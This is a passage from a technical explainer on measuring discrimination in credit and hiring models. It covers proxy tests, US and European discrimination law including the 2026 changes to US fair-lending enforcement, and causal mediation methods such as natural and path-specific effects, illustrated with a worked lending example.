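where π is the group's share of all records. B is the strength of evidence that the user requires, meaning how many times likelier group members must be than other people to have such a value. For a group that makes up 20 percent of the records, setting B at 19 gives a threshold of 82.6 percent. Sharma doesn't use one fixed threshold for every group because it would be much harder to reach for small groups. A threshold of 95 percent corresponds to a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the records and about 614 for one that makes up 3 percent.

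Measures that average over the whole population, such as correlation, can miss a group concentrated in a narrow range of a feature. In one of Sharma's simulations, such a group's share peaked at 91 percent, but the correlation between the feature and group membership was only 0.02. In the Adult census data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women.

The lender could delete a feature that the test flags, but would lose its contribution to accuracy. Sharma instead trains a second model to calculate a correction for each person from the other features. Adding the correction spreads the group more evenly over the feature's values. The second model uses group membership during training but not when scoring new applicants. In simulations, the correction reduced the highest group share by 35 to 72 percent, and every flagged feature then passed the test.

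Sharma also used the method on Californian census records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. With B set at 3, the test flagged education as a proxy for people who recorded their race as "some other race". They made up 11.7 percent of the sample but about 29 percent of those without a high-school diploma. One version of the adjustment reduced that highest share to 16 percent and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that the model would have lost without education.

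Several features that pass the test separately may together reveal a person's group, and Sharma's method does not check for this. Lenders seldom know applicants' race and usually estimate it from surname and address. The test corrects for errors in these estimates, but the correction fails if the feature being tested is part of the address, so lenders who estimate race this way cannot rely on the test for postcodes.

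More basically, the test does not show whether a feature is legitimate. In the invented example, Black people make up 75 percent of applicants in North and 50 percent overall, which corresponds to a B of 3. The test would flag postcode at a setting of 3 and pass it at 19, whether wealth or job losses caused the defaults. Education, the usual example of a legitimate ground for a hiring decision, failed the test on the census records. Sharma suggests choosing B partly by looking at features such as credit scores, which differ between racial groups but which lenders have already agreed to accept. That is a sensible way to keep decisions consistent, but it depends on prior agreement about which features are acceptable.

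### How US law supplies labels

For many organizations, that agreement comes from the law. US law recognizes disparate treatment, which means treating people worse because of a protected attribute. It also recognizes disparate impact, which means using a practice that is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971).

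A disparate-impact case in employment has up to three stages. The plaintiff first identifies a practice, such as a degree requirement, and shows that it disproportionately excludes a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose.

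In causal terms, the second stage determines whether a mediator is legitimate, and a mediator that passes can still lose that status at the third. Suppose a lender proves that postcode predicts default better than anything else in its records. Postcode may then count as a business necessity. If someone shows that rent payment records would predict default just as well with a smaller racial gap, the justification weakens, even though the causal graph is unchanged.

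How much this helps depends on what courts accept as a necessity. Tschantz reports that the concept has been diluted to cover almost anything that furthers a business's goals. Machine learning makes this worse because an algorithm selects features for their correlation with the outcome. If "job related" means only that a feature is correlated with job performance, nearly every feature in a trained model qualifies. The legal scholars Westreich and Grimmelmann would also require an employer to explain why its model predicts performance and to show that the model is not merely using some features to stand in for race. A path-specific analysis could help supply that explanation. The third stage has a similar weakness. Sharma notes an argument that a lender need not adopt an alternative that fails its "business objective", which the lender may define in terms of accuracy.

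A disparate-impact case can also concern either the total effect of a selection process or the effect of one step. According to Tschantz, the policy of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for employment discrimination, was to bring such cases only when the whole process produced a disparity. Private plaintiffs can challenge a single step. Suppose a degree requirement excludes many women and an interview favours women by the same amount. Under its policy, the EEOC would not bring a case, but a rejected woman could still sue over the degree requirement.

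### Why direct effects and disparate treatment are not the same

The direct effect of race and its effect through mediators do not map exactly onto disparate treatment and disparate impact, though there is some basis for equating the direct effect with disparate treatment. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* points out that plaintiffs who allege disparate treatment have to show a causal connection between the attribute and the decision. An employer who reads an applicant's race on a form and marks the applicant down for it creates a direct effect and also commits disparate treatment.

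A lender who redlines refuses everyone in certain postcodes because most residents are Black, and may never look at an individual's race. With postcode held constant, race makes no difference to the decision, so its direct effect is zero and its whole effect passes through postcode. Prince and Schwarcz nevertheless classify the deliberate use of a proxy as disparate treatment, so on their account disparate treatment can occur without a direct effect.

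A causal graph cannot show intentional discrimination because it leaves out motive. Two lenders might use the same formula, one to keep out Black applicants and the other because of job losses in North. Their graphs and path-specific effects would be identical, but only the first lender would have committed disparate treatment. Weerts and colleagues explain that US law limits disparate treatment to intentional discrimination and explicit classification by a protected attribute.

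A direct effect in an audit doesn't prove disparate treatment, because "direct" only means that the effect doesn't pass through any mediator in the auditor's graph. If the lender considers savings but the auditor has no data on them, an effect of race through savings will appear as a direct effect. With that data, the auditor would classify the same effect as indirect.

Indirect effects also do not correspond to disparate impact. In the vocabulary example, religion does not affect vocabulary, so its effect on the hiring decision through vocabulary is zero. The algorithm still rejects religious applicants disproportionately, which is enough for the first stage of a disparate-impact claim if the gap is large. Conversely, an effect through education may be large but lawful, because the employer can show that the job requires the education.

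Legal disputes also differ in that someone bears the burden of proof. An analyst labels each mediator as legitimate or a proxy before calculating an effect, but in court the parties dispute the label, and the result may depend on who has to prove it. The sceptic's presumption resembles the position after a plaintiff has shown a disparity, when the employer has to justify the practice or lose. Under the benevolent presumption, the person who objects would have to prove that the feature is a proxy. An auditor with no evidence either way about the applicant's shopping habits needs a rule about who loses, as a judge does when a claim is unproven.

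### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU and UK law draw a similar distinction, but in a different place. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. It requires no intention to discriminate, and with few exceptions an organization cannot justify it. Indirect discrimination is using a neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

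Weerts and colleagues show that some effects through mediators count as direct discrimination in Europe, because courts treat certain criteria as "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. In the British case *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. On a causal graph, sex affects the price only through retirement status, so the direct effect is zero. The court still found direct discrimination, because everyone the rule disadvantaged was a man.

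UK courts look for this kind of exact correspondence, but only in one direction. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group, though not everyone in the group needs to be disadvantaged. The Court of Justice of the EU has been somewhat more flexible. It held that a workplace ban on large political, philosophical or religious signs could be direct discrimination because some religions require large signs such as head coverings, even though other people might wear them for political reasons.

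Postcode probably falls short of both standards. The Court of Justice has held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin, and most postcodes are weaker evidence of it. A European lender that uses postcode could therefore expect a challenge to be for indirect discrimination and try to justify that use. A combination of features might be different. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that once admitted only boys. Having attended it does not reveal a person's sex, but attendance combined with being over a certain age might.

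The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed a female employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that this would not have happened if she had been a man. The tribunal rejected the claim, holding that she was dismissed because the relationship had broken down and that her sex was only part of the background. Changing her sex in a counterfactual might well have changed the outcome, but that was not enough to make sex the ground for the decision.

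### US law at the end of 2026

The US federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directs federal agencies but does not amend any statute. The Supreme Court's decisions allowing disparate-impact claims in employment and, since 2015, in housing remain in force.

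Lending has changed the most. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977, that regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", or disparate impact, to apply to credit. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), reversed this position and took effect on July 21, 2026. The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the kind of language about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes. The old regulation relied instead on congressional reports, including a Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims.

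Disparate treatment in lending remains illegal, and Prince and Schwarcz classify the deliberate use of a proxy as disparate treatment. It is hard to prove that a lender acted deliberately. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that CFPB examiners now look for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A lender's formula is unlikely to contain such evidence, since different motives can produce the same formula.

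Courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts to challenge three parts of the rule, including its removal of disparate impact (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It is the second suit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

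The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The EEOC has proposed rescinding its disparate-impact guidelines.

Many states disagree. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which told residents and businesses that protections against disparate impact remained "legal, enforceable, and effective". They argue that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute by order or rule. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules of their own.

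The legal status of postcode in a lender's model therefore depends on the loan and the state. For a mortgage, an applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the federal Fair Housing Act, and the lender would have to justify using postcode. For a car loan, the CFPB's rule limits the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to intentional discrimination, unless a court overturns the rule, but the applicant's state may still require a justification. An auditor who uses the law to label mediators would have to accept the path through postcode in some cases and block it in others, even if the model and the causal graph were the same.

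## Writing the chosen paths as an effect

After labelling the paths, an auditor has to calculate how much of the gap between two groups comes through the unfair ones. To do this, the auditor switches the protected attribute along those paths only, keeps it at its baseline value along all the others, and measures how much the average score changes.

### A lender with known equations

Suppose a lender gives each loan applicant a credit score (Y). The attribute A is 1 for a disadvantaged racial group and 0 for everyone else, who serve as the baseline. The score depends on the applicant's group, annual income in thousands of dollars (B) and an index of how prosperous the applicant's neighbourhood is (R):

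B = 50 − 10A + e_B

R = 40 − 15A + 0.4B + e_R

Y = 10 − 4A + 0.6B + 0.3R + e_Y

Income affects neighbourhood because people live where they can afford to. The e terms stand for everything else that influences each variable. They average zero and are independent of one another and of A, so the example has no confounding. Putting A = 0 and then A = 1 into the equations gives the group averages:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
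|---|---|---|
| Income (B) | 50 | 40 |
| Neighbourhood (R) | 60 | 41 |
| Score (Y) | 58 | 42.3 |

The gap is −15.7 points. A real auditor would have to estimate the equations, but knowing them lets the reader check every step by hand.

### Nested counterfactuals and natural effects

To isolate the arrow A → Y, the auditor changes A in the equation for the score but not in the equations for income and neighbourhood. The result is a nested counterfactual, written Y(a, M(a′)), where M(a′) is the value the mediators M would have had if the attribute were a′. The score equation combines that value with the attribute a. In the lending example, Y(1, M(0)) is the score of an applicant whom the lender treats as a member of group 1, but who has the income and neighbourhood they would have had in group 0.

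Nobody can observe this score, since it requires the same person to belong to both groups at once. In *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019) suggest thinking of the attribute as two switches that are always in the same position in real life. One switch affects the mediators, and the other affects the outcome by every other route. A nested counterfactual is the outcome when the switches are in different positions.

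The statisticians Robins and Greenland proposed effects of this kind in 1992. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined the natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE) as

NDE = E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]

NIE = E[Y(a′, M(a))] − E[Y(a′)]

where E means the average over the population. Both effects start from the baseline score, which is 58 in the lending example. For the NDE, the average of Y(1, M(0)) is 10 − 4 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 = 54, so the effect is −4. For the NIE, the average of Y(0, M(1)) is 10 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 41 = 46.3, so the effect is −11.7. The two add up to the full gap.

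In Pearl's hiring example, with men as the baseline, the NDE is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The NIE is the change if men had the same qualifications as women. A policymaker can also use the NIE to predict the result of a reform. If a law prevented employers from learning applicants' gender, any remaining difference in hiring would come from the indirect effect, which could be estimated from data collected before the law. Similarly, if the lender stopped using race and applied group 0's formula to everyone, a gap of −11.7 would remain.

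### Effects along any set of paths

The NIE combines everything that passes through income or neighbourhood, so it is no help to an auditor who accepts one and objects to the other. Pearl therefore defined a more general path-specific effect. The analyst picks a set of paths, which can be written π, and lets the change from a′ to a travel along the arrows in that set. Every other arrow carries the value it would have carried at baseline. The effect is

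PSE = E[Y(a along π, a′ along the rest)] − E[Y(a′)]

The path-specific effect is the NDE when π contains only A → Y, and the NIE when π contains every other causal path.

In a linear model without interactions, the effect along one path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. This method goes back to the path analysis that Sewall Wright developed in the 1920s, and Chiappa uses it to write a path-specific effect as a sum of such products. For the lender, it gives:

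| Path | Calculation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A → Y | −4 | −4 |
| A → B → Y | −10 × 0.6 | −6 |
| A → R → Y | −15 × 0.3 | −4.5 |
| A → B → R → Y | −10 × 0.4 × 0.3 | −1.2 |
| All paths | | −15.7 |

Suppose the auditor treats income as a legitimate mediator and neighbourhood as a proxy. Then the direct path and A → R → Y are unfair, and A → B → Y is fair. The remaining path, A → B → R → Y, passes through both mediators. Along it, members of group 1 earn less and therefore live in poorer neighbourhoods.

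An auditor might object only to the arrows A → Y and A → R, reasoning that the lender may take account of whatever follows from income. The unfair part of the gap is then −4 − 4.5 = −8.5. This matches the sceptical presumption in the previous section, under which a path is acceptable if it passes through a legitimate mediator. Another auditor might object to the direct use of race and, following the benevolent presumption, to every path through neighbourhood. The unfair part is then −4 − 4.5 − 1.2 = −9.7. If both auditors tolerate an unfair effect of up to nine points, the first will pass the lender and the second will fail it, although they agree on the graph, the equations and the label of each mediator.

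The choice also changes the nested counterfactual the auditor has to imagine. For −8.5, it is Y(1, B(0), R(1, B(0))). Income stays at its baseline average of 50 throughout, the neighbourhood index averages 45 and the score averages 49.5. For −9.7, it is Y(1, B(0), R(1, B(1))), which gives the same person two incomes, averaging 50 in the equation for the score and 40 in the equation for neighbourhood. The lender's equations make this counterfactual easy to calculate. Without them, the data may not determine it even if there is no hidden confounding, as the next section explains.

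### When the direct effect depends on the mediators

The effects add up neatly because the lender rewards income equally in both groups. Suppose it now gives members of group 1 only 0.5 points for each $1,000 of income instead of 0.6:

Y = 10 − 4A + (0.6 − 0.1A)B + 0.3R + e_Y

Group 1's average score falls to 38.3, and the gap grows to −19.7. Combining each group's formula with each group's mediators gives four averages:

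| | Group 0's income and neighbourhood | Group 1's income and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as group 0 | 58 | 46.3 |
| Scored as group 1 | 49 | 38.3 |

Moving down a column changes only the formula and gives a direct effect, which is −9 if the mediators have group 0's values and −8 if they have group 1's. Moving across a row changes only the mediators and gives an indirect effect, which is −11.7 under group 0's formula and −10.7 under group 1's. The analyst can explain the whole gap, from 58 to 38.3, by changing the formula first, which gives −9 and then −10.7, or the mediators first, which gives −11.7 and then −8.

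The direct effect varies because the lower reward costs an applicant 0.1 points for each $1,000 earned. That comes to five points on an income of $50,000 and four points on an income of $40,000. Pearl's NDE and NIE both start from 58, so they add up to −20.7, one point too many. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, reports the discrepancy as a separate interaction effect, here +1:

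−9 − 11.7 + 1 = −19.7

Pearl's own formula for the total subtracts the indirect effect of the opposite change, from a to a′, which here gives −9 − 10.7. The subtraction can make published tables confusing, because two negative entries can produce a positive total. When Berarducci and colleagues analysed the Adult census data with household relationship as a confounder, they found a direct effect of sex of −0.51 percentage points and a reversed indirect effect of −1.04. The total effect is therefore −0.51 − (−1.04) = 0.53 percentage points.

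Terminology varies too. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the natural indirect effect with the treatment held at 1, which gives −10.7 for the lender, but mentions the alternative of holding it at 0. Robins and Greenland called whichever effect comes first "pure" and the other "total", so −9 is the pure direct effect and −8 is the total direct effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) extends these labels to arbitrary sets of paths. For the auditor who objects only to the arrows A → Y and A → R, the unfair effect is now −13.5 if the fair paths carry baseline values and −12.5 if they carry group 1's values.

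The order does not always matter. In Plečko's analysis, direct and indirect paths interact only if the attribute affects the mediator and the outcome equation contains a term that depends on both the attribute and the mediator. If the two groups had the same incomes, the direct effect would be −9 in either order, even though the lender would still reward income unequally. Plečko proposes testing whether the interaction differs from zero and leaving it out of the breakdown if there is no evidence that it does. With a small sample, the test can easily miss a real interaction, so finding none is weak evidence that the order doesn't matter.

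Many lenders would also use a cut-off to turn the score into a yes-or-no decision. Losing four points then changes the decision only for applicants near the cut-off, and income affects how many applicants are near it. The order can therefore affect the results for approvals even under the original equations, where it does not affect the results for scores.

### Choosing the order

Nguyen and colleagues recommend choosing the order according to the research question. If the direct effect is not in dispute and the question is whether there is also an effect through the mediator, they would measure the direct effect first, at baseline. This gives a direct effect of −9 and an indirect effect of −10.7. The same reasoning suggests the opposite order, which gives a direct effect of −8, for a discrimination audit in which everyone accepts that the groups differ in income and the question is whether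 the lender also treats them differently.

The choice of effect also depends on who complains of discrimination. A rejected applicant from group 1 would ask what score she would have received, with her own income and address, if the lender had treated her as a member of group 0. On average, the score would have been eight points higher. Pearl's NDE, with group 0 as the baseline, instead measures what members of group 0 would lose if the lender treated them as group 1. In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) give one version of their formula from the disadvantaged group's side, subtracting the advantage that the group would have gained without direct discrimination.

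Each number also corresponds to a possible remedy. Applying group 0's formula to everyone would raise group 1's average to 46.3 and shrink the gap by eight points. Applying group 1's formula to everyone would lower group 0's average to 49 and shrink the gap by nine. An auditor who expects the lender to raise the lower scores should therefore report −8. Publishing all four averages would let readers calculate either figure.

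### Natural and controlled effects

Instead of letting each person keep their own mediator values, an analyst can fix the mediators at a single value m for everyone. The difference that the attribute then makes is the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = E[Y(a, m)] − E[Y(a′, m)]

Under the lender's original formula, the controlled direct effect is −4 at every income. Under the new formula it is −4 − 0.1B, or −6 for applicants who earn $20,000 and −12 for those who earn $80,000. The NDE of −9 is the average of these controlled effects over the incomes people would have at baseline.

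The natural direct effect can be zero when a controlled direct effect is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero because it holds aspirin at the level the patient would take without treatment, which is none. The controlled direct effect is not zero when the patient is made to take aspirin in both cases, with and without the drug.

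A controlled effect is useful for a spot check, such as comparing how the lender scores two applicants who both earn $80,000 and live on the same street. It cannot divide a gap between groups into parts, because there is no controlled indirect effect. Holding a mediator fixed blocks the paths through it, but the analyst cannot block the direct arrow from race to the score by holding variables fixed while race changes. Pearl solved this by changing the attribute separately for each arrow instead of fixing variables, which is why path-specific effects require nested counterfactuals.

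### Everyone, a subgroup or one person

An average over the whole population can hide discrimination that runs in opposite directions in different groups. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) gives the example of a startup that hires based on gender, age and whether the applicant has a PhD. Men's chance of being hired is 20 percentage points higher than women's among younger applicants and 20 points lower among older ones. Half of the population is young, so the effects cancel and the natural direct effect (NDE) is zero, although the company uses gender in every decision.

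In this example, more of the women applicants are young than old. Averaging over women alone gives a direct effect of 3.6 percentage points, which is how much their chance of getting the job would rise if the company treated them as men. Averaging over younger applicants alone would give the full 20 points. If the causal graph is right, a nonzero effect shows that the path is active, but the path can also be active when the average effect is zero.

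Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, combine the choice of people and the choice of paths in one definition. Let o be a set of known facts about the people of interest, such as their race and income. The path-specific counterfactual effect is

PCE = P(Y(a along π, a′ along the rest) = y | o) − P(Y(a′) = y | o)

The decision is fair for those people along those paths if the effect is zero. A looser version allows it to differ from zero by up to a tolerance τ. The facts describe people as they actually are, so the analyst can select members of group 1 and ask what would have happened to them in group 0. Many earlier definitions of fairness are special cases, and the general definition adds a new one, individual indirect discrimination:

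| Known facts | Paths | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Total effect |
| None, or the protected attribute | Direct | Direct discrimination in the system as a whole |
| The attribute and all other features | Direct | Individual direct discrimination |
| The attribute and all other features | All | Counterfactual fairness |
| The attribute and all other features | Through proxies | Individual indirect discrimination |
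| The attribute and the recorded outcome | Direct, or through proxies | Counterfactual error rate |

For a lender, the last row could mean looking only at members of group 1 who repaid their loans. Chiappa's path-specific counterfactual fairness applies to an individual, whereas Wu and colleagues' definition also covers groups of any size.

This choice matters under the new formula but not under the lender's original equations, where every member of group 1 loses the same number of points along each path. An applicant from group 1 who earns $70,000 would have earned $80,000 in group 0, so her direct effect is −4 − 0.1 × 80 = −12. An applicant from group 1 who earns $30,000 would have earned $40,000, so the direct effect is −8. If the lender tolerates a direct effect of up to ten points, its scores meet that limit for the average applicant but not for the one who earns $70,000.

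### The part of a gap that comes from confounders

Path-specific effects follow arrows forward from the attribute, so they cannot account for a gap that comes from a common cause of the attribute and the decision. Zhang and Bareinboim call this the spurious effect. They define it by imagining that everyone has the baseline attribute and measuring the difference that would remain between the two actual groups:

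SE = E[Y(a′) | A = a] − E[Y(a′) | A = a′]

The observed gap equals this effect plus the total causal effect among members of the disadvantaged group:

E[Y | A = a] − E[Y | A = a′] = SE + (E[Y(a) | A = a] − E[Y(a′) | A = a])

The lending example has no spurious effect. To create one, suppose that region of birth influences which group people belong to, and that the lender deducts five points from anyone born in the north. If 60 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0 were born there, the deduction lowers group 1's average score by three points and group 0's by one. Under the original score equation, the gap grows from −15.7 to −17.7. The added −2 is spurious because it would remain even if the lender treated everyone as a member of group 0 and everyone had the income and neighbourhood they would have had in that group.

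Zhang and Bareinboim invented a legal dispute in which a hiring gap is entirely spurious. A company hires only highly educated applicants. In this society, education makes people less religious, and religious people tend to live near places of worship. The company hires far fewer believers, and a rejected applicant sues. In a simulation with 5,000 applicants, the company hired every non-believer and no believers, a gap of −1, the largest possible. The direct and indirect effects of religion were both zero, and the spurious effect was −1.

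They also used their breakdown to predict how much of a gap would remain if a policymaker removed one source of it. In a simulated decision rule with a gap of 35.2 percentage points, removing the direct effect would leave 27.7 points, removing the indirect effect 30.6, and removing the spurious effect 12.1. A policymaker who looked only at causal paths would therefore miss the largest source. These sums can also depend on the order. Plečko shows that causal and spurious effects interact if the causal effect varies with the confounder, for example if the lender penalized group 1 more heavily in the north. The size of the spurious effect also depends on which variables the analyst counts as confounders, as the two analyses of the Adult data showed.

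The spurious part of a gap is the part that the attribute did not cause, and it can still be unacceptable. The disparity in the previous section's vocabulary example is entirely spurious, yet it could support a disparate-impact claim. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, found a spurious effect that raised the scores of African-American defendants on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They give birthplace as an example of a confounder and suggest that historical segregation may connect it with race. An auditor could reasonably object to a score that reflects segregation, so confounders need labels for the same reason mediators do.

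## Checking whether the data can reveal the effect

Without the lender's equations, an auditor has only records of past applicants, each with one group, one income, one neighbourhood and one score. A path-specific effect is identified if the causal graph and the distribution of those records leave only one possible value for it. If two sets of equations fit the graph and the records equally well but give different effects, more records of the same kind won't help the auditor choose between them.

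The simplest case has an attribute A, a score Y, mediators M (income and neighbourhood taken together) and recorded confounders C, such as region of birth. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same".

### What the auditor has to assume

Consistency links the records to potential outcomes: M = M(a) for anyone with A = a, and Y = Y(a, m) for anyone with A = a and M = m. An applicant's actual score is the score they would get if someone set their attribute and mediators to the values they already have. This fails when one recorded value covers several situations. For example, the auditor's index might be 41 for both a riverside district and a hillside one, while the lender marks down the riverside district for flood risk. Setting an applicant's index to 41 then doesn't determine a single score.

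Positivity requires comparable people in both groups. For every kind of applicant c, we need 0 < P(A = a | c) < 1, and any mediator values that occur in group a′ must also occur in group a. Positivity fails if no members of group 1 live in the most prosperous neighbourhoods. The natural direct effect depends on how the lender would score them there, and the records contain no such scores. A regression will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from poorer neighbourhoods.

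The auditor must also rule out hidden confounders. None may link the attribute and the score:

Y(a, m) ⊥ A | C

The previous section's deduction for applicants born in the north is an example. An auditor without birthplace records would count the resulting two-point loss as part of the direct effect and report −6 instead of −4.

Nor may a hidden confounder link the attribute and the mediators:

M(a) ⊥ A | C

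The share of people born in the north is 40 percentage points higher in group 1. If people born there also earn $5,000 less, group 1's average income is $2,000 lower for that reason alone. Without data on birthplace, the auditor would count this difference as an effect of race on income.

Finally, no hidden confounder may link the mediators and the score:

Y(a, m) ⊥ M | A, C

Suppose that family wealth averages the same in both groups and the auditor has no record of it. Each unit of wealth raises the neighbourhood index by one and directly adds 0.2 points to the score, and nothing else unrecorded affects neighbourhood. The auditor compares applicants from the two groups with the same income and neighbourhood. Because being in group 1 lowers the index by 15, the applicant from group 1 must have 15 more units of wealth to live in the same neighbourhood. The extra wealth adds three points to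 that applicant's score, so the direct effect appears to be −1 instead of −4.

*Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) explains this kind of error with a hallway light that has a switch at each end. If Alice sees the light come on without having touched her switch, she can infer that Uma pressed the other one. The switches are independent until someone takes the light into account, just as race and family wealth are independent here until the auditor holds neighbourhood constant. Assigning race at random would not prevent the error, because wealth would still affect where people live.

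### The assumption that no experiment can test

The mediation formula also needs cross-world independence:

Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′) | C

This means that where an applicant would have lived if they were in group 0 carries no information about how the lender would score them if they were in group 1 and their neighbourhood were fixed at any given value. The two quantities belong to different hypothetical worlds, one with A = a′ and one with A = a.

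The assumption can fail even when all the others hold. Suppose half of each group attended a particular college, which the auditor did not record. Its alumni network helps members of group 0 find homes in prosperous neighbourhoods but does nothing for members of group 1. The lender's outreach programme gives group 1 alumni extra points for living in a prosperous neighbourhood, and the lender ignores college for everyone else. College therefore affects only neighbourhood in group 0 and only the score in group 1, so it confounds neither group's records. But Y(1, R(0)) combines group 0's neighbourhoods with group 1's scoring, and college affects both.

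Suppose half the applicants are alumni. In group 0, alumni would have a neighbourhood index of 70 and other people 50. In group 1, the lender gives alumni 0.4 points per unit of the index and other people 0.2. Neighbourhood then contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 70 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 50 = 19 points on average. The auditor sees an average index of 60 and an average of 0.3 points per unit, and multiplies them to get 18, an error of 1 point.

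Experimenters could assign the attribute at random and record neighbourhoods, or assign both the attribute and the neighbourhood at random and record scores. Either way, they would see each applicant in only one world. In *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) separate "single world" models, whose assumptions an ideal randomized trial could check, from "multiple worlds" models, whose assumptions generally no trial can check. They allow exceptions such as the logic gates in a digital circuit. A lender's software is a partial exception, since an auditor with access to it can score the same application under both values of A. But the auditor cannot use the software to find out where an applicant from group 1 would have lived had they been in group 0.

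Cross-world independence follows if the background terms in different structural equations are independent of one another, as they are in the lending example. An auditor who writes down such equations is therefore assuming it, perhaps without noticing.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids cross-world counterfactuals and makes claims about mediation testable in future randomized trials. It divides the cause into parts that someone could change separately. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a nicotine patch, which delivers the nicotine in cigarettes without the smoke. For race in a loan decision, the parts might be the name on the application and the applicant's upbringing. Anyone using this approach has to defend that division, which brings back the dispute over what race consists of.

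### The mediation formula

Together, these assumptions turn a nested counterfactual into averages that the auditor can calculate. Leaving out C to keep the lines short:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | M(a′) = m] P(M(a′) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y(a, m)] P(M(a′) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y | a, m] P(m | a′)

The first line averages over the values the mediators could take. The second drops the condition on M(a′), which cross-world independence permits. As Shpitser notes, this step replaces a quantity no experiment could produce with the results of two ordinary experiments. One sets the attribute and the mediators and measures the score, and the other sets the attribute and measures the mediators. The third line uses consistency and the absence of hidden confounders to replace the experimental results with averages from the records. Positivity guarantees that the records contain the necessary averages.

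Restoring C and subtracting the baseline gives the mediation formula for the natural direct effect, where the sum runs over all values of c and m:

NDE = Σ (E[Y | a, m, c] − E[Y | a′, m, c]) P(m | a′, c) P(c)

Nothing in it requires straight-line relationships. Take a lender that approves or refuses loans, with neighbourhood as the only mediator and no confounders:

| Neighbourhood | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Approval rate, group 0 | Approval rate, group 1 |
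|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous | 60% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| Poor | 40% | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The lender approves 68 percent of group 0. It would approve 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52 percent if group 0 kept its neighbourhoods but had group 1's approval rates, so the natural direct effect is −16 percentage points. It would approve 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56 percent if group 0 kept its approval rates but had group 1's neighbourhoods, so the natural indirect effect is −12 percentage points.

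### Several mediators

To separate income from neighbourhood, the auditor writes the joint distribution as a product of factors, one for the distribution of each variable given its direct causes. The attribute A appears in the factor for each variable it directly causes. The auditor sets A to a in the factors where the arrow from A is on an unfair path, and to a′ in the others. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call the result the edge g-formula.

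One auditor in the previous section objected to the arrows A → Y and A → R but accepted A → B. For that choice, the formula is

E[Y(1, B(0), R(1, B(0)))] = Σ E[Y | A = 1, b, r] P(r | A = 1, b) P(b | A = 0)

with the sum over all incomes b and neighbourhoods r. In the lending example, this average is 49.5 and the effect is −8.5, as before, but the auditor can now calculate both from the records without knowing the equations.

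### When one mediator has to take two values

Another auditor accepted A → B → Y but objected to every path through neighbourhood, including A → B → R → Y. The edge g-formula cannot express this choice, because the factor for income would need A = 0 for one path and A = 1 for the other. Writing out the counterfactual shows what is missing:

E[Y(1, B(0), R(1, B(1)))] = Σ E[Y | A = 1, b, r] P(r | A = 1, b′) P(B(0) = b, B(1) = b′)

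The last factor is the share of people who would earn b in group 0 and b′ in group 1. The records contain only one income per person, as would the results of any experiment.

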